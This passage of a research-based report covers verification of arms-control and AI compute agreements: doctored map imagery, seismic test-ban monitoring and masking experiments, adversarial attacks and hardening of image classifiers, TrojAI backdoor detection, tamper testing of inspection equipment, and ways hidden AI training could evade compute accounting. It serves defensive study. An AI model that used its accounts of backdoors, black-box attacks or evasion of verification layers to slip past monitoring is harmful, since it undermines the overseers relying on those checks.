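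In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle found a cruder example on the maps of the Russian company Yandex. Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026) reports that Yandex used copied pieces of forest to cover a military site near Kronstadt, where Russia had stationed missile batteries. Yandex had previously only blurred such places. Images on Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's services showed the batteries until April 2026, after which Russia seems to have moved them. Marko Eklund, a military expert, told Yle that the disguise made no operational sense, since foreign armed forces do not rely on Yandex. Strick found the repeated patches easy to spot but noted that a less repetitive edit, perhaps made with AI, could have been harder to identify from the picture alone. He had also found copied forest over a military area in Seoul on Naver, a South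 Korean map service.

An inspectorate can guard against altered images by comparing a random sample of its purchases with a second supplier's images. If it buys 20 altered images of a site over several years and checks a random 5 per cent of all its purchases, it has about a 64 per cent chance of checking at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). At the IAEA's current volume, this would require about 140 extra images a year. A state that hides a site this way must keep altering every image of it, and each one adds to the risk of being caught.

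The calculation assumes that the second supplier's image is genuine. A government can usually give orders only to companies within its reach, so suppliers in different countries offer the best protection. A state that is home to many suppliers is the hardest to check. Old images can also disappear. By the time Kristensen published his findings, Bing Maps had replaced its picture of Volkel with a new one that was also missing the storage area.

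## Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests and experiments on masked signals

An underground explosion sends out its seismic waves only once, so inspectors who doubt a recording can't request another, as they could with a satellite image. Stations in many countries record the waves, so a state has much less control over this evidence than over its own customs forms. The harder problems for software and analysts are detecting the waves among other ground vibrations and identifying what caused them.

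### From ground motion to a suspected explosion

Seismometers record continuously. Software commonly picks out signals by comparing the average motion over a short recent period with the average over a longer one. When the ratio exceeds a threshold, the software marks the possible arrival of a seismic wave. A good station may detect tens or even hundreds of signals a day, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical assessment from the US National Academies.

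The software then works out which arrivals at different stations belong to the same event. To locate the event, it guesses a place, depth and time, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the guess until the calculated times fit the recorded ones. Nobody has fully mapped how rock varies inside the Earth, so the result is an area rather than a point. Accuracy matters because the test-ban treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. Depth also helps identify the event, since one more than about 10 kilometres down is unlikely to be an explosion.

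Two kinds of wave travel through the Earth's interior. P-waves push and pull the rock in the direction they are moving and arrive first. S-waves shake it from side to side and travel at about 60 per cent of the speed. The delay Δt between them shows how far away the event was:

distance = Δt/(1/v_S − 1/v_P)

Here v_P and v_S are the speeds of the two waves. If P-waves travel at 6 kilometres a second and S-waves at 3.6, a delay of 20 seconds means the event was 180 kilometres away.

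The same two waves help to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, which produces mainly P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S-waves. A high ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength (the P/S ratio) therefore suggests an explosion. For larger, more distant events, analysts can also use surface waves, which are stronger in a shallow earthquake than in an explosion with P-waves of the same size. In small events the surface waves disappear in the noise, so analysts rely on P/S ratios from stations within about 1,600 kilometres.

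The National Research Council estimated that, if nobody tried to conceal an explosion, monitors could detect one equivalent to about 200 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, about 20 tons where they had stations in the region, and about 5 tons with instruments at a test site. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons.

False alarms are a problem here too because earthquakes are common. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and about 210 exceed magnitude 3. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those 210, it would produce about two false alarms a day, or more than 750 a year. North Korea, by comparison, carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

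### The test-ban network and its software

The CTBTO had three certified stations in October 2000 and 264 in February 2011. At the end of 2025 it had 293 of the planned 321, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Type of station | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Waves in the ground | 110 | 120 |
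| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the sea | 11 | 11 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

Another eight stations were complete but not yet certified, and work had not started on 13. The gap matters most for the primary seismic stations, because the data centre generally uses the auxiliary ones only after the primary network has detected an event. The network for radioactive gases is less complete, with 26 certified systems out of a planned 40. These gases can escape from an underground explosion and show that it was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot do.

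The stations authenticate and encrypt their data and send them to Vienna over dedicated links. Member states can keep their own copies, so a later alteration would be easy to discover. A deliberate gap in the data is harder to recognise because innocent gaps are common. In 2025 the communications network was available 96.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 99.5 per cent, and the CTBTO attributed most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. The Russian stations that stopped transmitting in 2019 nevertheless drew attention, because several stopped within days of each other.

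At the CTBTO's International Data Centre, software groups the arrivals into a list of events, which analysts correct by hand and publish as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In 2025 a working group of member states approved the use of NET-VISA, a machine learning program, to produce the initial list. The annual report describes this as a major advance but does not announce that the centre has switched to it.

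NET-VISA uses Bayesian statistics to find the set of events that best explains what all the stations recorded. It starts from probabilities estimated from past data, such as the chance that each station detects an event of a given size, and then accounts for both detected and missing signals. If a sensitive station near a supposed event recorded nothing, the event becomes less likely.

The treaty leaves member states, not NET-VISA, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, though the CTBTO gives them a version of its list without the events that clearly look like earthquakes. If NET-VISA made an error, the first list would omit an event, misplace one or include a false one, and analysts could correct it if they noticed. Governments can also run their own software on the raw data. The United States has its own monitoring system, which shares 22 seismic stations with the CTBTO but also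 uses classified sources.

Other uses of machine learning at the data centre are at an earlier stage. *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Chi, 2025) invited researchers to a CTBTO meeting in May 2026 on machine learning and high-performance computing. The CTBTO's *2026 NDC Workshop* page, for the national data centres that analyse the network's data, lists AI methods for radioactive gases as a discussion topic. *ML, DL and HPC* (Burnaev, 2025), a keynote talk at a CTBTO conference, proposed deep learning to identify the sources of infrasound and the isotopes in air samples. Burnaev works at a Russian university and was presenting ideas rather than tools that the centre uses.

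The centre is also preparing software that compares the waveform of a new event with those of past events. This technique can find very weak signals, and Los Alamos researchers tested it in their experiments on masking.

### How well models identify explosions

Researchers have used neural networks to distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes for decades. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1990 study in which a network distinguished earthquakes from past nuclear explosions in Nevada with 97 per cent accuracy.

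A newer statistical method, developed by researchers at the Australian National University and Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, does slightly better on American tests. Explosions and earthquakes deform the surrounding rock in different patterns, which seismologists can reconstruct from the waves. The method calculates which kind of source fits an event's pattern better. EarthSky's *Underground nuclear tests now 99% detectable* (2024), a reprint of a press release from Britain's Royal Astronomical Society, reports that the method raised the success rate on 140 known American explosions from 82 to 99 per cent, which reduced the number missed from about 25 to one or two.

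The method also identified all six North Korean tests, which is a more independent check because the researchers had developed the method with data from Nevada. But six successes out of six are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The researchers also analysed 1,149 earthquakes and misclassified some of them as explosions, but the press release gives no false-alarm rate.

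North Korea's 2017 nuclear test shows why better methods are useful. According to EarthSky, several existing methods failed to establish that it was a nuclear explosion, although estimates put its yield at between 100,000 and 370,000 tons of TNT. The difficulty was in classifying its seismic waves, which were easy to detect.

Kong and colleagues tried to make a deep learning model work better in places not covered by its training data. One part of the model learns from the recorded waveforms, and another receives the P/S ratio. They used data from 90 underground chemical explosions and nearly 300 other events, almost all of them earthquakes, in Nevada, Wyoming, Washington state and California. They scored each model on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating explosions from other events.

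When the test data came from the same regions as the training data, deep learning scored 0.99 with or without the P/S ratio, while the ratio alone scored 0.87. This test was easy because a random split can put recordings of the same explosion into both the training and the test data. When the models were trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, deep learning did much worse than before, the P/S ratio lost only a little accuracy, and the combined model did best.

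The results from new regions are the relevant ones for a test ban, because a monitor may have thousands of earthquake recordings from a country but none of an explosion there. The monitor therefore cannot count on the 0.99 figure. Kong and colleagues warn that a deep learning model may learn where or when its training events happened instead of a real difference between earthquake and explosion waves. Reassuringly, they found that their own model relied mainly on the P- and S-waves.

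Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, compared several models that sort recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States into earthquakes, explosions, noise and "surface events" such as avalanches and rockfalls. Most of the explosions were probably quarry blasts. On a test set with equal numbers of each type, the two best models were right 92 and 94 per cent of the time. The best of the older models, which use features chosen by scientists, reached 89 per cent. The hour of the day was among the most useful features for that type of model, because quarries blast during working hours. This feature helps an earthquake service keep quarry blasts out of its records, but it is unrelated to the physics of a nuclear explosion.

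The researchers then tested their preferred model on a larger set of events that they had kept out of training. Some of its apparent errors were errors in the labels, which analysts had assigned by hand over two decades. To estimate how many labels were wrong, they asked experienced analysts to re-examine cases in which the model's prediction had high confidence but differed from the catalogue label.

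| Label in the catalogue | Events | Model agreed with the label | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 33,719 | 87% | 0.2–5% |
| Explosion | 3,490 | 84% | 0.3–6% |
| Surface event | 769 | 84% | 1.5–8.4% |

The model gave 4,528 catalogued earthquakes a different label. It labelled most of these, at least 2,265, as explosions, along with about 2,930 catalogued explosions. If the catalogue is right, more than four in ten of these "explosions" were earthquakes, although the model was correct on 87 per cent of all earthquakes. In worldwide monitoring, where nuclear tests are much rarer than quarry blasts are in the Pacific Northwest, false alarms would make up a far larger share of the events labelled as explosions.

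The label errors affect any score that researchers calculate from such a catalogue. If 5 per cent of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect model can agree with only 95 per cent of them. Six analysts reviewed 17 supposed explosions that the model had confidently classed as something else at more than two stations. All six agreed that five were earthquakes and four were explosions, but they were not unanimous about the other eight. Three senior analysts also checked up to 50 supposed earthquakes and found that nine were explosions. Kong and colleagues found a similar problem in their Californian data, where the official list of earthquakes included six of the researchers' own explosions.

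These were honest mistakes, probably spread over many kinds of event, so they may do less damage than the false truck labels in the experiment with vehicle recordings. But they show that a few false labels could go unnoticed for years, even in a catalogue that experts maintain carefully. They also give a reason to keep the P/S ratio in a combined model, because the ratio is based on physics and does not depend on labels.

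### Explosions hidden by earthquakes

In all these tests, the models received signals that had already been detected. Los Alamos researchers studied the detection step itself, asking whether waves from an earthquake can prevent a detector from picking up an explosion. They wanted to test the US assessment's 2012 conclusion that earthquakes cannot effectively mask explosions.

Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) used a correlation detector, which compares incoming data with a template, the recording of an earlier explosion at the same place. Two explosions at one site send their waves through the same rock, so their recordings look alike even if one is much weaker. The detector slides the template along the data and reports a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold. In a simplified form, the similarity is

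s/√(s² + n²)

where s is the strength of the explosion's signal and n is the strength of all other ground motion. If the two are equal, the similarity is about 0.71. If the other motion is ten times as strong, it falls to about 0.10, although the explosion itself has not changed.

Few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, so the researchers took real recordings of explosions at the Nevada test site, scaled them down to imitate smaller ones, and added them to real seismic data. They did not simulate small explosions on a computer because, Joshua Carmichael said, there were "too many unknowns" in the high-frequency waves to do this accurately. The seismic data covered two separate months in 2019 and came from one group of sensors in the CTBTO's network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025). Because the researchers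 knew what they had added and when, they could count how often the detector found it.

In ordinary background noise, the detector detected a buried explosion of 1.7 tons 97 per cent of the time. When an earthquake's waves overlapped with those of the explosion, the rate fell to 37 per cent. If false alarms are negligible, detecting nothing reduces the odds of such an explosion about 33-fold in ordinary noise (1/0.03) but only about 1.6-fold when an earthquake's waves overlap (1/0.63).

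The researchers found an even larger drop, from 92 to 16 per cent, for signals from earthquake swarms and other repeating natural events. This result, which is about earthquakes hiding other earthquakes, suggests that catalogues leave out many small events during a swarm, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). These omissions matter for machine learning because developers also use catalogues to choose examples of "noise". If a catalogue omits a small earthquake, a model may learn to treat its waves as noise.

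According to the researchers, an earthquake can hide an explosion only if the explosion is so small that just one group of sensors could detect it and no telltale radioactive material escapes from the ground. The study tested only seismic data, but monitors have other sources of evidence, and the Seismological Society of America considers it unlikely that an earthquake would be enough to hide an explosion completely. On-site inspections could also help, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force.

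The seismologist Paul Richards raised two objections in a 2026 comment, one about the size of the explosions and one about how often an earthquake and an explosion would coincide by chance. Carmichael and co-authors replied that they had measured how often the detector fails when the two coincide, and that a coincidence in which it fails "appears to be rare". The detector misses 63 per cent of explosions masked by an earthquake. If earthquakes overlapped with 1 per cent of small explosions by chance, masking would cause it to miss about 0.6 per cent of all explosions (0.01 × 0.63), and its overall detection rate would fall only from 97 to 96.4 per cent.

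This calculation treats every overlap as a coincidence, so its average holds only when nobody is acting strategically. The drop to 37 per cent comes from one group of sensors and one type of detector, so it is not a forecast for deliberate evasion either.

The reply points out that the original article made no claim about how useful a 1.7-ton explosion would be to a state that carried one out. An explosion that small is well below the detection limits in the 2012 assessment. The worldwide limit was nearly 120 times as high, the regional limit was about 12 times as high, and even instruments at a test site had a limit of about 5 tons. The correlation detector can find such a small explosion because it already has a recording of another one from the same place.

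The new study therefore contradicts the general statement that earthquakes cannot mask explosions, but it does not show that they can hide explosions of the sizes the assessment's committee expected monitors to detect. The committee judged that, apart from tests too small to detect, only two methods of evasion deserved serious discussion, and neither used earthquakes. The National Research Council also concluded that better monitoring had made evasion more difficult. The Los Alamos experiment does not overturn that judgement for larger explosions. For very small ones, monitors now have a reason to calculate detection rates separately for periods with and without earthquakes, and they can use the study's method to do so.

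### Masking and attacks on models

Masking obscures the signal rather than attacking the model. When an earthquake's waves cover those of an explosion, a human analyst may have as much trouble detecting the explosion as the software does, whereas people rarely have as much trouble with adversarial images as models do. Training a model to resist manipulation would not restore the signal, but a sensor in another place or of another type might still have recorded the explosion.

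No public study appears to have tested a treaty-monitoring classifier for seismic data against deliberate manipulation. The published error rates come from natural earthquakes, quarry blasts, scientific explosions and past nuclear tests, none of which were meant to mislead a model. Attacks on models that analyze satellite images do not show how a seismic classifier would perform under attack, because they depended on controlling pixels or the scene in front of a camera.

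Seismic monitoring may be harder to deceive, for two reasons. Waves pass through many kilometres of uneven rock, which would probably blur a carefully shaped signal, much as distance blurred the printed patterns in the desert trial. Each station also records a different version of the event, so a signal that misled a model at one station might not mislead one at another. But these are arguments from physics, and nobody has published a measurement of how easily such signals would mislead a model such as NET-VISA.

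## Which defences have been tested and how well they work

A defence that stops every known attack can still fail against an opponent who studies it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. Few of the defences below have been tested this way.

| Defence | Kind of test so far |
|---|---|
| Training a model on altered images | Standard attacks with knowledge of the model |
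| Mathematical guarantees | Proof against any opponent, within narrow limits |
| Software that looks for altered inputs | Attacks by opponents who knew the defence and often won |
| Backdoor detectors | Blind tests, with few backdoors built to escape them |
| Retesting equipment with random settings | Tampering that the developers wrote themselves |
| Secure copies of operators' data | Field trial in a working plant |
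| Six-part framework for satellite analysis | None reported |

### Seals, signatures and staged scenes

Much like a seal on a container, data authentication reveals interference with a camera's pictures but does not prevent it. The camera uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each picture. The inspectorate checks the code when the picture arrives, and if anyone has changed even one pixel on the way, the code no longer matches. Including a running number in the calculation also reveals missing or repeated pictures. This works only if the key stays secret, so the camera needs a case that shows signs of tampering or erases the key when somebody opens it.

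Inspectors can authenticate data from an operator's own instruments in much the same way. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, describes a Sandia system that sends the inspectorate a cryptographically secured copy of the operator's readings. Sandia and Euratom tried it at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant in Britain. The system protects the readings only from the point where they are copied, so an operator could still mislead inspectors by weighing a container that has the expected weight but not the declared contents. Authenticating a camera's images likewise doesn't prevent an operator from putting dummy fuel in front of it.

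Combining several devices makes staging harder. *Chain of Custody Backbone System Evaluation Experiments* (DeLand, Griego and colleagues, 2013) describes an American project to track nuclear weapons with electronic seals and with sensors on individual items and in the surrounding building. Someone who wanted to swap an item would have to make the readings from all these devices agree.

Measuring a warhead is harder because the host country will not let foreign inspectors see the design. One method compares the warhead with a stored measurement of a genuine one. Marleau, a Sandia researcher, told R&D World that inspectors would have no access to the stored measurement or the detector, and the host would have to take the measurement itself. Inspectors would then have little reason to trust the result.

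The host also has access to equipment that inspectors bring themselves. Under New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, and it stored the equipment between uses. Inspectors could do little more than check that the detectors responded to a radioactive source.

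### Retesting equipment with random settings

In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to find hidden tampering without taking the equipment apart. They assumed that a host government could defeat most seals, locks and passwords unnoticed. Their method comes from software development, where programmers feed a program random inputs, known as fuzz, to see whether it crashes. In differential fuzz testing, programmers give the same inputs to two versions of a program and compare the results.

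For arms control, inspectors first run their clean equipment through a secret sequence of random settings and record the readings. The host then takes the equipment away to check that it is safe and leaks no secrets, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it. After the treaty measurements, the host returns the equipment and the inspectors repeat the secret sequence. If the readings differ by more than chance would explain, the equipment has changed. This tests the hardware, firmware and software together, whereas a check of the main program's code would miss a change made elsewhere.

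Radioactive decay is random, so two honest readings never match exactly. The researchers sorted the gamma rays from a small caesium source into J = 1,024 energy channels and compared each pair of readings with

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (p − p′)²/(p + p′)

Here p and p′ are the counts in one channel in the first and second readings. If the readings differ only by chance, the result is about 1. For example, a channel with 100 counts in the first reading and 115 in the second adds 225/215, or 1.05, to the sum.

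The researchers took 100 readings of 30 seconds each. They wrote two hidden programs, both meant to make a warhead with missing material look complete. The first acted only during the hour of the planned inspection. The random settings included the detector's clock, which they varied over three hours, so about a third of the readings should have triggered the program. With an alarm threshold of 2, the clean detector raised no alarms and the altered one raised 38. Ten readings would have given a 98 per cent chance of at least one falling within that hour.

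The second program adjusted the total count towards the value a genuine warhead would give. It caused alarms in 70 of the 100 readings, this time with a threshold of 4. The clean detector had one clear false alarm, on its first reading, perhaps because it was still starting up. The researchers say they set the thresholds somewhat ad hoc, to allow for changes in the surroundings. They also repeated each sequence in the same place within a few hours, while real equipment would travel and come back weeks later. If each reading has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a sequence of 100 readings is nearly 10 per cent.

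The test shows that the method works against tampering that the random settings happen to trigger. Vavrek and colleagues point out that a program that responds only to weapons material would go undetected in a test with caesium. Inspectors could use uranium and plutonium sources instead, but the logistics would be more difficult. The method is also less useful for devices that protect warhead secrets by giving only a few bits of output, because there is little to compare. The researchers recommend it as one tool among many for making cheating too difficult or expensive.

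### Hardening the model

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to make a classifier itself more resistant. For each training image, software searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, and then adjusts the model so that it labels the altered image correctly. In symbols, developers look for the model settings θ that minimise the average of

max loss(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

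where x is the image, y its correct label and ε the largest change the developers allow for.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy hardened models lose on unaltered images by comparing 186 of them with ordinary models. The hardened models came from a public ranking, which tests them on standard photo collections with a fixed set of four strong attacks.

| Number of categories and size of the change | Hardened models | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Accuracy lost against the same or a similar design |
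|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, up to 3.1% of the brightness range per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| 10, limited total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| 100, up to 3.1% per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| 1,000, up to 1.6% per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last row is the most reliable measure of how much hardening lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because Bunzel had figures for an unhardened model of exactly the same design to compare with each of the 30 models. The averages include models from as early as 2018. Newer ones do better, but even the most robust model in the first row, which got 93.6 per cent of unaltered images right, got only 75.3 per cent right under attack.

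Whether hardening a model is worthwhile depends on how many violators would try to deceive it by altering images. Suppose an ordinary model detects 95 per cent of plants in unaltered images and 40 per cent in altered ones, while a hardened model detects 87 and 70 per cent. The hardened model finds more plants overall only if more than about one violator in five alters the images. An inspectorate that authenticates its files may reasonably expect a smaller share to do so.

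Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. The figures above are for faint changes across a photograph, so they are little guide to how well it works against a large printed pattern, and even less against a false roof. A method developed for one sensor may not suit another. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) finds that a method designed for ordinary and radar images is poorly suited to hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of colour, because it ignores the information in those bands.

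Certified robustness replaces trial and error with a proof. In randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability p under noise of strength σ, a theorem guarantees that no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, so the guarantee does not cover even that. It does hold against an opponent who knows everything about the defence, which no experiment can establish.

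Formal verification uses logic to check every possible input within set bounds. It works for small networks, but the computation required rises steeply for large ones, and some methods cannot handle all the operations in a modern model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, even fields such as avionics use formal methods mainly where regulations require them.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and tries to reject altered inputs before they reach it. This has worked poorly in tests. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who got past ten such detectors, and others who defeated 13 defences of various kinds by designing an attack for each. Later theoretical work showed that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. Sandia's check for traces of alteration and detectors of manipulated satellite images would also need to be tested against attacks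 designed to defeat them. An inspectorate could also flag any input that looks unlike the training data, but a proof shows that this cannot work reliably when the inputs it should flag overlap with that data, as they would if a state made a weapons plant look like a warehouse.

NIST judged in 2025 that only adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification had held up well enough to be promising against evasion. All three reduce accuracy or need more computing time, and building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate remains an open problem. Vassilev and colleagues add that researchers test defences under such different assumptions that their results often cannot be compared.

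### Looking for backdoors

The best tests of backdoor detectors come from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted detectors, which evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen, some with backdoors and some without. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that two approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast, but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that changes the model's answer. It takes far more computing, but was probably more successful.

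Detectors that did well in one round of the competition often did badly on models from another. Combining detectors from different teams helped. Backdoors that worked less reliably were sometimes much harder to find. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose backdoors worked at least 95 per cent of the time, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round with a different task, making backdoors less reliable had made little difference to detection.

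Models that had not been tampered with caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. A satellite model that had learned to associate reactors with rivers might be flagged for the same reason, and that association would be a real weakness even though nobody had planted it.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each repair as the share of the backdoor's success rate it eliminated times the share of the model's normal accuracy it preserved. A repair that cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Several methods did well, but none could guarantee a model free of backdoors. Reese and colleagues say that the programme did little work on backdoors designed to evade detection, the kind a government would be most likely to use.

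An inspectorate is probably better off keeping bad data out in the first place. Vassilev and colleagues recommend access controls, records of where each example came from, and checks that remove suspicious examples before training. Those checks work better when an attacker has corrupted a large share of the data than when only a few carefully chosen examples are corrupted.

### Sensors, random checks and analysts

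Deceiving a camera and a radar at once should be harder than deceiving either alone if analysts compare their results separately and the two fail independently. A single model that merges all the data offers less of this protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attack on one type of input can mislead such a model even when the other inputs are intact, and that training on several types of clean data does not seem to help. Adversarial training may also become impractical because developers have to cover so many combinations.

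Random choice protects equipment as well as material accounts. Vavrek and colleagues suggest making several copies of a measuring system, picking one at random for use and taking others apart to check for tampering. Suppose there are ten copies and dismantling always exposes tampering. If inspectors use one and dismantle one of the rest, the host's chance of getting a tampered copy into use undetected is at most 28 per cent, however many copies it alters. If they dismantle three, it is at most 13 per cent. The method needs no secret algorithm and no assumption about how the host tampers, but it uses up equipment.

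Human review catches crude mistakes, but only in the images that the model flags. If deception has lowered the model's detection rate to 40 per cent, even perfect analysts find at most 40 per cent of violations, and also checking a random 5 per cent of the unflagged images raises this only to 43 per cent. Sending analysts the cases where the model is unsure helps more with accidental errors than with deception, since an altered image can make a model very confident in the wrong answer.

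Jingjie He proposed a broader framework for satellite analysis in 2025, with six parts:

- control of access to data and models, and of their quality
- more robust analysis systems
- better monitoring by the satellite systems
- more knowledge and awareness among staff
- risk management that adapts to new threats
- plans for recovering when something goes wrong

The proposal reports no test of these measures, alone or together. The first has the strongest support, because the attacks that worked best in experiments relied on access to image files, labels or the model. Support for adapting rests more on history. RAND cites the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept finding ways to counter each other's radio and radar. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust* (Schanfein and Rynes, 2022) also proposes a method for verifying the data streams that AI systems produce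 for safeguards.

### Secrecy and shared trust

Restricting access to a model removes one of the most effective ways to attack it. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers who can submit inputs and see the model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts to succeed. RAND's test on small photographs showed that hiding the model's design helps less.

A government accused on the basis of a secret model can fairly complain that it cannot check whether the model made a mistake or a rival influenced the training. Handing over the model would not fully resolve this, because nobody can read a network's internal numbers the way a programmer reads source code. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work on backdoors that no examination could detect, though it is unclear whether anyone could build them in practice. Handing over the model would also give the government everything it needed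 for a white-box attack.

In fuzz testing, both sides can know the method and examine the equipment, and only the random settings stay secret. Vavrek and colleagues considered using machine learning to compare the readings, but thought a simple statistic might be easier to negotiate into a treaty. A classifier of satellite images has no such simple substitute, so the inspectorate has to earn trust another way.

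An inspectorate that keeps its model secret can treat a flagged site as a lead and then make its case with evidence that anyone can examine. The IAEA's case against Syria rested on uranium particles, purchases and water pipes, and would have been just as strong if a secret model had first identified the building. Clean results are harder to defend, because the inspectorate has no further evidence to show a government that suspects the model missed a rival's plants.

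A supervised test might help, in which the suspicious government supplies 100 images of its own and learns only how many the model classified correctly. A score of 90 would put the model's true accuracy on such images between about 82 and 95 per cent. The total would give away much less than 100 separate answers. But a government that could repeat the test often enough might work out which images the model gets wrong, so the two sides would have to agree on a limit to the number of tests.

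## What this means for agreements on AI computing power

A compute agreement limits the computing power that companies and governments use to build or run AI, or requires them to report it. Most proposals focus on specialised AI chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which large developers run by the thousand in data centres. Developers use the chips for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which a trained model answers questions or carries out tasks. Published work on verifying compute agreements consists of proposals and laboratory tests, and the tests cover only a small part of what an agreement would need.

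### What an agreement might limit

| Possible limit | What a verifier has to know |
|---|---|
| Number of chips a country or company owns | How many chips exist, who has them and where they are |
| Size of a training run | How many operations the run took, on all the chips it used |
| Uses of a data centre | What kind of work each chip is doing, and when |

A limit on the number of chips is the easiest to check because inspectors can count them. But the same chip can simulate the weather or train an AI model, so the limit also restricts harmless work.

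A limit on training runs is more selective. According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report any run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors can't count operations directly, so they have to work with chip-hours. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (an assumed but realistic speed), a run of that size takes

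10²⁶/(4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A data centre with 10,000 such chips would need about nine and a half months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The operator has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so confirming a little over a fifth of them would rule out a run that needs 69 million chip-hours. Twenty such centres have 1,752 million, and if they could all work on one model, the verifier would have to confirm about 96 per cent. Distributed training allows separate data centres to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in it to make verification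 harder, and they think a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small centres.

The size of a training run is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a finished model can gain ability by reasoning for longer or attempting a problem many times, sometimes at a cost comparable to that of a small training run. A limit on training would not cover these gains. The paper interprets recent research as showing that training thresholds are still useful as a first screen, but that an agreement would also need rules on inference.

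### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could oversee large-scale AI work, defined as thousands of AI chips running for several months. The verifier has four tasks: confirm that declared models came from the declared work, check that these models meet the agreed rules, confirm that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper proposes six sources of evidence, which it calls layers.

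| Layer | What it would measure | Readiness | Stated weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own log of its activity | Some versions already common | Suppliers that states may not trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips; analysis methods still missing | Technical and security problems; the strongest versions need new hardware |
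| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with the declared work | Could fit existing chips; sensors and analysis still need work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Nearly ready, with precedents | Depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff accounts and inconsistencies between them | Fairly simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people can lie |
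| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, computer intrusion | Already exists | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They think operators could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. The layers that rely on people need far less preparation, and defectors have exposed secret weapons programmes. But a defector may take years to come forward, and the most advanced AI models change within months.

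The proposal depends heavily on the layers being largely independent. Suppose each of the six layers has a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If they fail independently, together they detect about 95 per cent of violations. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the other three, the six detect only 64 per cent. The technical layers seem likely to share some failures, because they all need equipment inside a site that the inspected state controls.

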